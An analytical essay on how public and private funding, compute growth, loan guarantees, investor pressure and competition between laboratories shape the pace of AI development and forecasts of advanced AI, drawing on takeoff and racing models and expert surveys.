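Computing power per dollar doubles every year, so doubling the computing budget per researcher brings the hardware forward by only one year, and a 90% cut delays it by a little over three. During the AI winters the doubling took 18 months to two years, so a 90% cut would have delayed the hardware by five to seven years. That is a long delay for a speech recogniser, but human-level AI was too expensive even without a cut. Moravec thought it would take 100 million MIPS, which would have cost $100 billion for a single machine at the 1990 price of $1,000 per MIPS.

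The model leaves out how many researchers it takes to have the necessary ideas. Moravec didn't believe that ten would be enough, because discoveries depend on luck and luck "depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that they needed a formula for how computers and researchers together produce discoveries. Whitfill and Wu's elasticity of substitution describes this trade-off between computers and researchers, but nobody has measured it reliably yet.

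Research on neural networks, the basis of today's AI, continued on small budgets, as it needed only a few people and modest machines. In 1969 a group at Edinburgh published an early network that learned to associate pairs of patterns. Geoffrey Hinton, who later did much to develop the field, finished his doctorate there in 1977, when the department was shrinking. His thesis was on how a computer can combine pieces of visual evidence into a consistent whole.

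Its practical success required better hardware, which later came from other industries. Demand for personal computers made processors cheap in the 1980s and 1990s. In 2012, Hinton and two students trained a network that transformed image recognition, using two graphics cards designed for video games. Larger AI grants in the 1970s could hardly have produced such chips, because the whole field was a tiny part of the chip market.

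This also makes the AI winters a poor guide to what a funding stop would do now. When governments cut AI budgets in the 1970s, computers kept getting cheaper at the same rate. Today AI companies are the main customers for the most powerful chips, so a cut would also slow the fall in prices and could delay AI longer than Moravec's calculation implies.

### What a national project could buy

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how large such a programme could be in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US output, which would be about $122 billion a year today. The Apollo programme reached 0.8%, today's equivalent of about $244 billion a year.

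Berg and Ho supposed that the government spent $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware and each dollar buying 30% more computing power every year. If the project then used all its chips on a single training run for 100 days, it could perform about 10²⁹ operations. A second calculation, which pooled the AI chips that American buyers were likely to acquire anyway, gave about three times as many. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹, about 10,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4. They thought a national project could reach this by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the trend.

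Half of that gain requires no new money. If the government brought existing chips under one organisation, the largest project would have four to five times as much compute, which is worth about a year.

The training run would need about 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could find it, because energy companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power plants in 2027. Officials could give the project priority under the Defense Production Act, which lets them put national needs ahead of other orders. But a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and researchers would still need time for the smaller experiments that precede a huge training run.

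These estimates date from mid-2025, and private spending has since exceeded them. The table compares the two historical programmes with forecasts of what AI companies will need.

| | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Combined cash outflow of Anthropic and OpenAI, 2027 | 106 |
| Project on the scale of Manhattan | 122 |
| Project on the scale of Apollo | 244 |
| Outside money for eight large AI builders, average to 2030 | 240 to 300 |
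| Capex of six American cloud companies, 2027 | 1,300 |

A Manhattan-scale budget could cover the forecast cash outflow of the two leading laboratories in 2027. An Apollo-scale budget would nearly replace the outside money that Bank of America expects the eight builders to need. Neither could replace the industry's whole investment, but a government would not have to, because the large companies pay for most of it from their own earnings.

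The project would no longer put AI two years ahead, though. If it started in 2027 and also took about three years, it would finish around the end of 2029. Epoch had expected private companies to reach that scale at around the same time, so the project would mainly prevent a delay.

Public money would add the most compute after private buyers had left, when it could keep open factories and building sites that would otherwise close. In a boom, it would mostly push up the price of chips.

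### Guarantees instead of grants

A government can also support AI without paying for it directly, by guaranteeing companies' loans. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was looking to banks, private equity and "maybe even governmental" sources to finance its expansion. According to City AM's *AI bubble fears deepen as Altman denies state support demands*, she said that a guarantee lowers the cost of loans and lets a company borrow more against the same equity. She answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop.

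A government guarantee could lead to much more building. If lenders will normally pay for 70% of a data centre, an owner with $30 billion can build $100 billion worth. If a guarantee persuades lenders to pay for 90%, the same $30 billion supports $300 billion of construction. The government pays nothing at first, but if the tenants fail, taxpayers owe far more than the owner invested.

Investors took the remark as a sign that private money was running short, and AI shares fell. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that governments should not pick winners and that taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad decisions. He suggested that governments might instead build and own AI infrastructure and keep the profits. This would also bring public money into AI, since governments could sell compute to OpenAI, but the public would receive any profits in return for the risk.

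Governments have the most reason to rescue an industry when its collapse would bring down the banks. Adair Turner, a former chair of Britain's financial regulator, told City AM at the time that an AI collapse was unlikely to do this, because banks held more capital than in the past and the AI industry lacked the hidden connections behind earlier crises. AI companies have borrowed much more since then, and the Federal Reserve now counts AI among the main risks to the financial system. Even if AI losses threatened the banks, a government could protect them without rescuing an AI laboratory.

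### Would other states carry on?

The public programmes announced by 2025 mostly supported chip factories and shared computers. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for semiconductor factories. China created its third national chip fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. The European Commission proposed in early 2025 to put €20 billion into very large AI data centres, as part of a €200 billion plan that relied mostly on private investors. Together the three programmes come to less than a sixth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend in 2026. The announced totals also cover several years, so the amounts spent each year are smaller.

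The Gulf states have more to invest because their sovereign wealth funds manage several trillion dollars. Computer Weekly's *What happens if Silicon Valley’s AI investment bubble bursts?* argues that American companies would turn to such governments after a crash. OpenAI already has close ties to the Gulf monarchies, which want to become centres of technology. On this view, authoritarian rulers would keep funding the pursuit of superintelligence after private investors gave up, and the crash might matter little in the long run.

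These rulers can wait longer for a profit than a pension fund can, and they don't have to persuade voters. But the article gives no estimate of how much they would pay. A fund that tried to replace $240 to $300 billion a year of outside money would soon have a dangerous share of its wealth in one industry. They would also need export licenses for advanced chips, which the United States can refuse.

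A state could also keep developing AI at much lower cost by copying what others had already achieved. Computer Weekly gives the example of DeepSeek, the Chinese company that claimed to have built a strong chatbot for a few million dollars. Copying would preserve a national AI industry through a slump, but it would do less to bring about an intelligence explosion, since a state that follows the leaders also slows down when they do.

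### How public money behaves

Governments usually take longer than private investors to decide. Japan announced its project in 1981, a British committee recommended a response in 1982, and Alvey began in June 1983. Two years later, the British government had allocated only £133 million of its £200 million, according to Hansard (1985), the record of the British Parliament. Meta raised $15 billion in November 2026 after two days of calls to investors. Governments can act quickly in an emergency, but they first have to agree that there is one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US officials used the Defense Production Act more than 100 times.

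Public funders can accept losses that would deter private investors. The US military supported AI through the disappointments of the 1960s because it feared missing a breakthrough. But when its priorities changed, the laboratories had few other sources of money. A company that loses one investor can approach hundreds of others, but British AI depended so heavily on one research council that Lighthill's report could damage the whole field.

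A military motive would probably also bring secrecy. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that the leading American laboratories are so vulnerable to Chinese espionage that the government should be more involved in securing them. Tighter security would make it harder for rivals to copy new methods, but it could also slow research if scientists could not discuss their results or needed clearance to join. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo program as a model because it involved much more of society.

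A national project would also concentrate chips, which brings the trade-off that Moravec and Hanson debated. One organisation could attempt a training run that no company could afford, but if it chose the wrong method, fewer independent teams could try another. This danger is greatest before anyone knows how to automate AI research, when more approaches mean more chances of success. Once the method is known, having many chips in one place matters more.

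Some writers expect governments to act even without a financial crisis. "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, predicts that around 2026 or 2027, American officials will become so alarmed by AI's progress that the national security state takes a leading role. A slump could weaken that motive if AI progress slowed too. Officials would be more likely to pay if AI was still improving quickly, or if they believed China was catching up.

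The elections of November 2026 made a large public programme in the United States less likely. Voters backed limits on data centres. Members of Congress would have to approve the budget for a national project, and many of their constituents do not want the buildings it would pay for. Berg and Ho suggest that the government could requisition electricity from nearby plants to get enough power quickly, and they note that the original Manhattan Project forced homeowners to move. Either step would be far harder to defend now than in wartime.

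## How competition and investors direct the money

A laboratory has to decide how to use its chips, whether governments, investors or customers paid for them. Competition encourages research on stronger models, while customers, shareholders and the risk of lawsuits can push the laboratory towards other uses or a slower pace. But moving compute from research to serving customers slows AI progress less than one might expect, as long as total compute keeps growing.

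### Three uses for the same chips

Four papers from October and November 2026, all by the same economist, share a simple model of this choice. Gan (2026) uses it in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* to study competition between laboratories. Each laboratory divides all its compute among serving customers, capability research, which produces stronger AI models, and safety research, which makes AI models less likely to cause harm.

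The model covers a takeoff period. Capability, F, is 0 when AI can do all of a laboratory's software engineering and 1 when it outperforms the best human experts at almost all mental work. In between, it grows at this rate:

growth of F per month = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the laboratory's total compute and x is the share it uses for capability research. The function φ(F) represents recursive self-improvement and gives the research productivity of a model with capability F. Gan assumes that the same compute produces ten times as much progress at the end of the takeoff as at the start.

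The elasticity ε determines how much research speeds up when compute increases. Gan sets it at one half, which makes the pace proportional to the square root of research compute. Quadrupling research compute therefore only doubles the pace, and halving the compute slows research by about 29%. The value is an assumption, though Tadepalli used a similar exponent for compute, 0.45, in his analysis of Anthropic.

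In the standard scenario, compute doubles every six months, and the laboratory uses 50% of it for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The takeoff lasts 18 months, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the laboratory halves its research share, the takeoff lasts 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. Without any growth in compute, the same cut would delay an 18-month takeoff by 7.5 months. The delay is shorter when compute grows because the laboratory has more of it by the time it reaches each later stage.

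The pace depends only on the product of x and K. A laboratory that loses half its chips therefore slows down exactly as much as if it switches half its research chips to serving customers, but in the second case it earns revenue from them.

### How laboratories divide their compute

The available figures suggest that research and development takes at least half of compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, collects estimates by Epoch AI that put the share at about three quarters for OpenAI in 2024 and about half in 2025. The 2025 estimate for Anthropic is about 60%.

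Anthropic's accounts give firmer upper limits on the share of compute spending that goes to serving paying customers. According to Tom's Hardware, that share was at most 44% in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. Revenue grew 14-fold over that year, while the cost of serving those customers rose only about 2.3-fold. Anthropic could therefore earn far more from its customers while giving them a smaller share of its compute.

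The accounts do not separate safety research from other research. In one week of 2026, it took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute.

Suppose that shareholders seeking profit made Anthropic cut research from 66% of its compute to 50%. Under Gan's equation, research would slow by 13%. If the company's total compute doubled every six months, its research compute would return to the earlier level within two and a half months. Shareholders would slow research more if they also stopped the company from buying more chips.

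The division of compute also affects who should give some up for extra safety research. In the standard scenario, taking one percentage point of compute from capability research delays the end of the takeoff by about three days, so customers wait longer for better models. The delay per point is smaller when research has a large share. Gan calculates that once this share exceeds about 64%, taking compute from research harms customers less than taking it from them directly, for the same reduction in risk. Anthropic may already be above that level, but its published figures count some internal use and free users together with research.

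### Why laboratories race

In Gan's racing model, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. A year's lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a laboratory one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three were level. If any of them loses control of its AI, all three lose everything, but each considers only its own loss when it decides how fast to go.

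A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces risk by at least this much:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Risk means cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe. With Gan's numbers, the threshold is 8.3 percentage points, of which 7.5 come from competition for the prize. If a common rule set one research share for everybody, nobody could win the prize by going faster, and the threshold would be 0.25 points.

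| Situation | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff, months |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 |
| Three laboratories, with the prize half as sensitive to speed | 8% | 29.4 |
| Common rule allowing at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 |
| Three laboratories, with no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 |
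| Common rule without a time limit | 0.06% | 69 |

These results depend on several strong assumptions. Gan chose the value of κ that makes three laboratories use 50% of their compute for research, so the model cannot prove that the prize drives them. The model also assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. With a 25% chance, the threshold for delay in the race falls to 1.7 points. Laboratories in the model gain nothing by serving customers, because revenue does not count towards their payoff.

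The model also treats the cost of capital in an unusual way. If the discount rate rose from 3% to 12% a year, the threshold would rise from 8.3 to 10.5 points, and laboratories would race harder because later returns would be worth less to them. In reality, expensive capital also means fewer chips, but in the model compute grows at the same rate whatever investors charge.

Investors add to the pressure because many of them profit from the spending. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) points out that Amazon and Google, which resell Anthropic's models, also own part of the company and sell it compute. If Anthropic bought less compute, both would lose sales. OpenAI's fundraising also supports other companies. Mint noted in September that Oracle could justify borrowing for data centres only as long as OpenAI could pay for them. Lu Zhang, an investor quoted by Investing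 News Network, thinks the big technology companies cannot risk letting a competitor control the supply of compute, "so they have to invest".

A laboratory that slows down alone may achieve little. In Gan's model, if one of the three laboratories cuts its research to the level set by the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. Total risk then falls by 27% as much as it would if the rule bound all three. Anthropic seems to reason similarly. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as promising to admit outside evaluators on its own but to slow down only if the whole industry does. Later in the month that Amodei called for slower development, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

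The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September would not remove this pressure, because it calls for internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed.

### What slows a laboratory down

Paying customers compete with researchers for chips, and Anthropic has more demand than it can serve. This competition could weaken once the shortage ends. Gan cites an estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand for AI output is just above one, which means that a 10% price cut raises the quantity sold by slightly more than 10%. A laboratory that had already served everyone at current prices would have to cut prices to sell more, so it would gain little revenue by moving more compute to customers.

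Shareholders may want profits sooner than founders do, but at Anthropic they have little formal power to insist. The seven founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on key matters, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). This protects the company from shareholders who want quick profits, but also from any who want more caution. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some investors would value the shares less for that reason.

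Even if outside investors don't hold a majority of a company's votes, the company still needs investors to raise more money. They can refuse to buy new shares or demand a lower price. This gives them more influence over a laboratory that is short of cash than over Anthropic, which still has most of the money it raised.

Public scrutiny can discourage a company from listing its shares. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "given everything happening with safety" it would be ill-advised to go public in 2026. By staying private, OpenAI avoids some disclosure but gives up a large source of capital.

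Liability gives a laboratory a financial reason to be cautious, for example by testing a model more before releasing it, even if its owners care only about profit. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its models could cause harm and that it might have to pay for it. But a catastrophe could cost far more than a company owns, so the threat of damages covers only part of the risk.

Laboratories have some freedom to delay. According to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026), Anthropic postponed training a powerful model because of security concerns. Its investors stayed with it, and it later completed its record share sale. But one postponed model is much easier to finance than years of slower progress, because the company can keep selling the models it already has.

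### The September 2026 sell-off

When Amodei called for slower AI development in September and other executives agreed, AI and chip shares fell around the world. Investing News Network reports that investors moved money from chip makers into software and the big technology companies. Steve Sosnick, an analyst at Interactive Brokers, warned that a rethink of AI spending would affect the whole economy. But chip shares recovered within about a week, helped by the success of a new AI assistant from Meta, and the Nasdaq Composite ended the quarter slightly higher.

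Suppliers, which would lose sales if laboratories bought fewer chips, suffered most. Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares, so the fall did not directly measure how investors thought a slowdown would affect them. The move into big technology companies suggests that some investors thought lower AI spending would help the buyers, who would keep more of their cash. A hyperscaler's shareholders might therefore accept a slowdown more readily than a chip maker's.

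The market may have recovered quickly because investors decided that a modest slowdown would do little damage, or because they never believed that one would happen. The second explanation seems more likely, because the executives had made no binding agreement to slow down. Talk of restraint did not cut off the industry's funding, but the sell-off is therefore weak evidence of how investors would react if laboratories actually slowed down. Companies that had borrowed on the assumption of rapid growth would probably resist a long slowdown much more strongly.

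### Slowing AI through finance

Most of the proposals that Gan discusses limit compute or risk directly. One, from the AI Futures Project, would require laboratories to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. By Gan's equation, the takeoff would then last about 33 months instead of 18. Financial measures would affect the total amount of compute more than how it is used.

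A government could tax AI chips, and the economist Charles Jones has asked whether such a tax should pay for safety research. If a 25% tax made laboratories with fixed budgets buy a fifth fewer chips from the start, research would be about 11% slower, but the takeoff would last only 1.3 months longer. The tax lowers the amount of compute but not its growth rate, so a government would have to keep raising it to keep slowing progress. If chips were scarce, sellers might also offset much of the tax by lowering their prices.

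A tax on all chips also raises the cost of serving customers. Cloud providers can tell training from inference, so a government could perhaps tax training alone. Exempting safety research would be harder, because the same experiment may make a model both safer and more capable. Other economists, cited by Gan, find that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risks.

Investors could also make funding conditional on slower research. They have the most influence over a laboratory that needs their money soon, and little over hyperscalers that can pay from their own earnings. Anthropic's long contracts limit what it could save by slowing down, so investors could more easily ask it to move compute to customers or safety research than to cut spending. But some contracts are flexible. From early 2027, Anthropic can cancel its agreement with SpaceX's AI business on 90 days' notice, which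 would save about $3.1 billion a month once the compute is fully delivered.

Limits on bank lending would mainly hurt neoclouds and other companies that depend on debt. Regulators already monitor AI loans, but to protect the banks rather than to slow AI. Outside money pays for at most about a fifth of the largest builders' planned investment, so even a complete ban on bank lending would leave most of that investment in place. Other lenders might also replace the banks.

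A lending limit could have a larger effect if it reduced the number of rivals. In Gan's main scenario, research falls from 50% of compute to 11% when the number of laboratories drops from three to two. But this assumes that each remaining laboratory accounts for half the industry's risk instead of a third. If each laboratory's risk stayed the same, the threshold for delay in Gan's formula would fall only from 8.3 to 7.5 points, and research would fall much less. The model also leaves out the possibility that the survivors would buy the failed laboratory's chips.

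### Would laboratories catch up afterwards?

An objection to any temporary slowdown is that laboratories could make up the lost time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* makes this objection precise. If compute doubles every six months, it quadruples in a year. A laboratory that starts its research a year late then needs only one eighth of its compute, instead of one half, to follow the same path, because one eighth of the larger total is the same number of chips as one half of the original.

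If it uses only that eighth, it stays a year behind and can give the remaining three eighths to customers or safety research. If it goes back to using half its compute for research, it moves faster than it would have a year earlier. It then completes the takeoff 23.2 months after the original starting date, according to Gan's equation, so the one-year pause delays it by only about five months.

This assumes that somebody keeps paying for new chips during the pause. A financing slowdown removes the extra compute that makes catching up possible. The table applies the same equation to several kinds of interruption that all start when the takeoff begins. Compute grows at the old rate after the first year in every row except the last.

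| During the first year | Months until the end of the takeoff | Delay, months |
|---|---|---|
| Research and compute growth continue | 18 | none |
| Research stops, compute keeps growing | 23.2 | 5.2 |
| Research continues, compute stops growing | 25.1 | 7.1 |
| Research and compute growth both stop | 30 | 12 |
| Research continues, compute never grows again | 31.7 | 13.7 |

In this example, a year without new compute delays a laboratory more than a year without research. A laboratory that stops research for a year has four times as many chips when it resumes, while one that loses its funding keeps working but ends the year with the same number. This assumes that compute normally doubles every six months. If it grew more slowly, a laboratory would miss out on fewer chips when funding stopped and gain fewer during a voluntary pause. Funding also rarely stops completely, so laboratories could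 usually still catch up somewhat.

Compute growth also affects agreements between countries. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a rival six months behind a leader that has stopped improving its AI. At the start of a pause, the rival needs 12 months to catch up. If both countries' compute keeps growing during the pause, a rival that secretly restarts after two years needs only 5.74 months, which leaves the leader less time to notice and respond. This warning time would not shrink if compute stopped growing in both countries, but a funding crisis that hit only the leader would make it easier for the rival to catch up.

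## What forecasts assume about funding

Every forecast of advanced AI makes some assumption about funding, even if only implicitly. Some expert surveys have included direct questions about it. Forecasters who build models have to assume how spending will change, and that assumption can move the forecast date by years.

### Asking experts about money

Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed 21 participants at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. They asked when AI would reach four milestones, such as holding a conversation well enough to pass as human or doing Nobel-quality science, and how $100 billion a year of funding would change the dates.

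The extra money moved the predictions by only a few years, according to *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), a summary by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. Because of a typo, some participants read $1 billion instead of $100 billion, so the exact size of the effect is unreliable.

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports why participants were sceptical of massive funding. Many thought that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers. Several expected massive funding to slow the field down, because scholars would turn to administration and making money. Others cited Japan's Fifth Generation project as a well-funded failure and preferred modest grants to many groups with different approaches. Goertzel and colleagues thought this scepticism was sincere, since the participants would have gained most from the money.

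The money has since arrived, largely in the form the participants advised against. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on chips for a single family of methods, and AI has improved quickly. But the participants may still have been right about 2009. Few people knew then that large neural networks would improve so much with extra compute, so a funder could easily have spent $100 billion on methods that failed.

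AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked machine learning researchers to imagine that AI research had received half as much funding over the previous decade, so that a laboratory with $20 million a year would have had $10 million. It then asked how much less progress they would have expected. Each researcher answered three of five such questions.

| What researchers imagined for the past decade | Median loss of progress | Number of answers |
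|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 71 |
| Half the funding | 40% | 68 |
| Half the effort on training data | 40% | 71 |
| Hardware costs falling 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 64 |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 |

The funding question is about a smaller budget, while the hardware question is about slower growth. A laboratory that gets half the money every year still has a budget that grows at the same rate. If compute doubles every six months, the laboratory is always six months behind where full funding would have put it, and after ten years it has missed only about 5% of the progress. For the hardware question, the rule of Whitfill and colleagues would give a loss of about 46%, close to the researchers' 50%, if cheaper hardware had been the only source of extra compute.

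The researchers' answer of 40% for funding is therefore much higher than the rule implies. Perhaps money mattered in other ways before 2016, for example by paying for researchers. The answers may also be rough guesses, because researchers can judge how half the budget would have affected their own projects, but nobody has seen how the whole field would have developed with half the money.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the five questions in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. A slower fall in the cost of computing again had the largest estimated effect. Researcher effort and algorithms now had the smallest, with funding and data in between. Grace and colleagues concluded that the answers were too similar across the five factors to support the common view that cheap computing was the dominant cause of progress. But suspiciously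 many answers were 0% or 100%, which suggests that some people misunderstood the questions. An appendix to the 2025 journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) repeats this warning but omits the conclusion about cheap computing.

Futurism's *Tip the Scales* reports a more recent survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that "scaling up" current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher who holds this view could still expect a funding cut to delay progress, because laboratories also spend money looking for new approaches.

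### What the headline dates leave out

The best-known result of the 2023 survey is a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The question didn't specify whether a collapse in AI investment would count as a disruption, so some may have allowed for a collapse and others may not have.

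The survey also covered 39 narrower tasks, such as writing a machine learning paper. It counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year. Under that definition, a slump that bankrupted most of the industry would change the answer only if it also held back the richest laboratory.

The survey's questions about automating all occupations, unlike those about all tasks, did not include the assumption of no disruption, and the forecast date was seventy years later, in 2116. Grace and colleagues mention disruption as a possible explanation, but the two sets of questions differed in other ways too, and they do not know what caused the gap. The gap therefore does not show how much delay researchers expect from wars, crashes and other disruptions.

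Small changes in the wording of survey questions shifted forecasts by more than many funding delays would. Researchers who named the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. It also reports wide disagreement in a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. A funding delay of two or three years would be hard to detect in answers that vary this much.

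The median researcher in the 2023 survey thought there was about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The median estimate of the chance of a dramatic speed-up in technology was 20% within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and 80% within thirty years. On these estimates, a speed-up would most likely come more than two years after machines reach that level, late enough that laboratories would need new chips, and perhaps new money, before it happened.

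### How models treat spending

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, made spending an explicit part of an influential forecast. She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then estimated when a developer could afford that compute, based on the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and what she called "willingness to spend".

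In a forecast that compared computers with brains, Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of US output. She expected the price of computing to halve roughly every two and a half years, and the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years. Together, these trends would double effective compute about every nine months, with more than a third of the growth coming from bigger budgets. Once spending reached its limit, it could grow only as fast as the economy, and effective compute would double about every 14 months.

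Cotra's path implies a training run of about $2.8 billion in 2028. Nesov estimated that a system that year would cost $140 billion. If the system lasts four years and a training run occupies it for three months, the run's share of that cost is about $9 billion. That would be about three times the spending on Cotra's path, but still far below her limit.

In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, spending responds to AI's success. Investors spend much more once AI has proved useful, and the extra money helps AI advance from doing a fifth of the economy's mental work to doing all of it. Davidson's central estimate was that this transition would take about three years. Investment has since surged, as in the model. But in the model, spending keeps rising until it reaches a limit, whereas in late 2026 investors became more cautious while AI was still improving.

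The 2025 forecast by Whitfill and colleagues went further than either model by making OpenAI's projected spending the main reason for later dates.

The AI Futures Project, which supplied the example behind Gan's 18-month takeoff, used revenue as an anchor in its 2026 updates. A forecaster can use revenue to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability by asking how much AI would earn at that level and how long sales will take to get there. Suppose AI able to do most office work would earn $10 trillion a year, a figure invented for illustration. Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning about $130 billion a year in late 2026. Their combined revenue would reach $10 trillion in about three years if it quadrupled every year, and in more than six if it only doubled.

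Revenue affects such a forecast because it is a sign of how useful AI has become and because it pays for the next chips. OpenAI's flat sales in the autumn could justify a later date for both reasons. But a price war could reduce revenue while AI was becoming more useful, and the forecaster would then mistake lower prices for slower progress.

The AI Futures Project also gives dates on the condition that progress runs as fast as is feasible. This condition rules out a decision by laboratories to slow down. It is less clear whether it also rules out a shortage of investment, because a laboratory that can't afford more chips may already be going as fast as it can. How such a date compares with an ordinary forecast depends partly on whether the ordinary forecast allows for a funding slump.

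*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that money may matter little in the end. It estimates that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, or at least 600 times as fast as human research effort. Once AI contributed as much research effort as humans, their combined effort would grow far faster than before, even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100.

Funding could make a large difference to when that condition is met. On these figures, human research effort grows by about 4% a year, and AI's would grow by 24% a year after a hundredfold slowdown. Suppose AI now contributes a thousandth as much research as people do. It would catch up in a little over two years at the old rate, but would take almost forty after the slowdown. Growth could be impressive in either case once AI had caught up, but the slowdown would delay it by decades. A loss of funding alone would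 be unlikely to slow progress by a factor of 100, but a much smaller slowdown could still delay the catch-up by years.

### Why the next few years may carry most of the chance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AGI was most likely to arrive while spending was growing fastest. Companies can raise their AI budgets from millions to hundreds of billions of dollars only once, and the number of AI researchers can't keep growing at its recent rate for long. If these increases don't produce AGI by about 2030, later progress will be slower and the wait may be long. Benjamin Todd has made a similar case, with a turning point around 2030.

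The argument starts from uncertainty about how much effective compute AGI requires. Suppose each tenfold increase has a 10% chance of being enough if the earlier ones were not. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the chance of reaching AGI is 10% a year. If it only doubles each year, the chance falls to about 3%, because a doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

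The table extends the example to several paths over ten years. "Fast" means one tenfold step a year and "slow" means 0.3.

| Growth of effective compute | Chance within four years | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Fast for ten years | 34% | 65% |
| Fast for four years, then slow | 34% | 46% |
| Slow for two years, fast for four, then slow | 24% | 46% |
| Slow for ten years | 12% | 27% |

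In the second row, three quarters of the ten-year chance falls in the first four years. The third row adds a two-year slump at the start, which lowers the four-year chance by ten percentage points but leaves the ten-year chance unchanged, because companies can still make the budget increases they skipped once the slump ends. A slump greatly lowers the ten-year chance only if investors never return, or return with much less money.

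The example exaggerates the slowdown if algorithms keep improving. At recent rates, compute grows about 3.55-fold a year and algorithms improve about 3.5-fold, for a combined gain of slightly more than one tenfold step. If compute growth fell to 1.55-fold but algorithms kept their pace, each year would still bring 0.73 of a step, and the yearly chance would be about 7% instead of 3%. It would fall to 3% only if algorithmic progress also slowed, to about 1.3-fold a year. This could happen if researchers couldn't run enough experiments, but it is less likely if AI takes over much of the research.

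The tenfold steps also probably don't all have the same chance. A forecaster who thinks current systems are close to automating AI research would give the next step or two far more than 10%. This strengthens the argument for concentration, but it also makes a loss of funding matter less, because even slow growth would soon cover the few steps left. Funding matters most to a forecaster who thinks the goal is several steps away but achievable with money that companies could still raise.

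### How earlier warnings fared

*AI and Compute* (2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned that growth in the compute used to train AI models was about to slow. A model released in 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a famous image-recognition model from 2012, a growth rate of about fivefold a year. But training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused data congestion among the many processors that trained them. The report concluded that developers almost certainly could not overcome all three problems well enough to maintain that pace.

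The prediction was literally correct, because the largest training systems have grown only about 3.5-fold a year since 2022. That still amounts to about 150-fold growth in four years, which was enough to keep compute central to AI development.

CSET's expectations about what would follow were less accurate. It thought researchers would rely more on better algorithms and hardware, and would turn from "brute-force" methods to systems for specific applications. Its example was AlphaFold, which made great progress on a long-standing problem in biology without record amounts of compute. Algorithms did improve rapidly, but the leading laboratories also kept increasing their budgets, mostly for general-purpose models. CSET also advised policymakers to concentrate on attracting and training researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on compute. The advice about researchers still makes sense,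 but a country that had neglected chips because it expected compute to matter less would have fallen behind.

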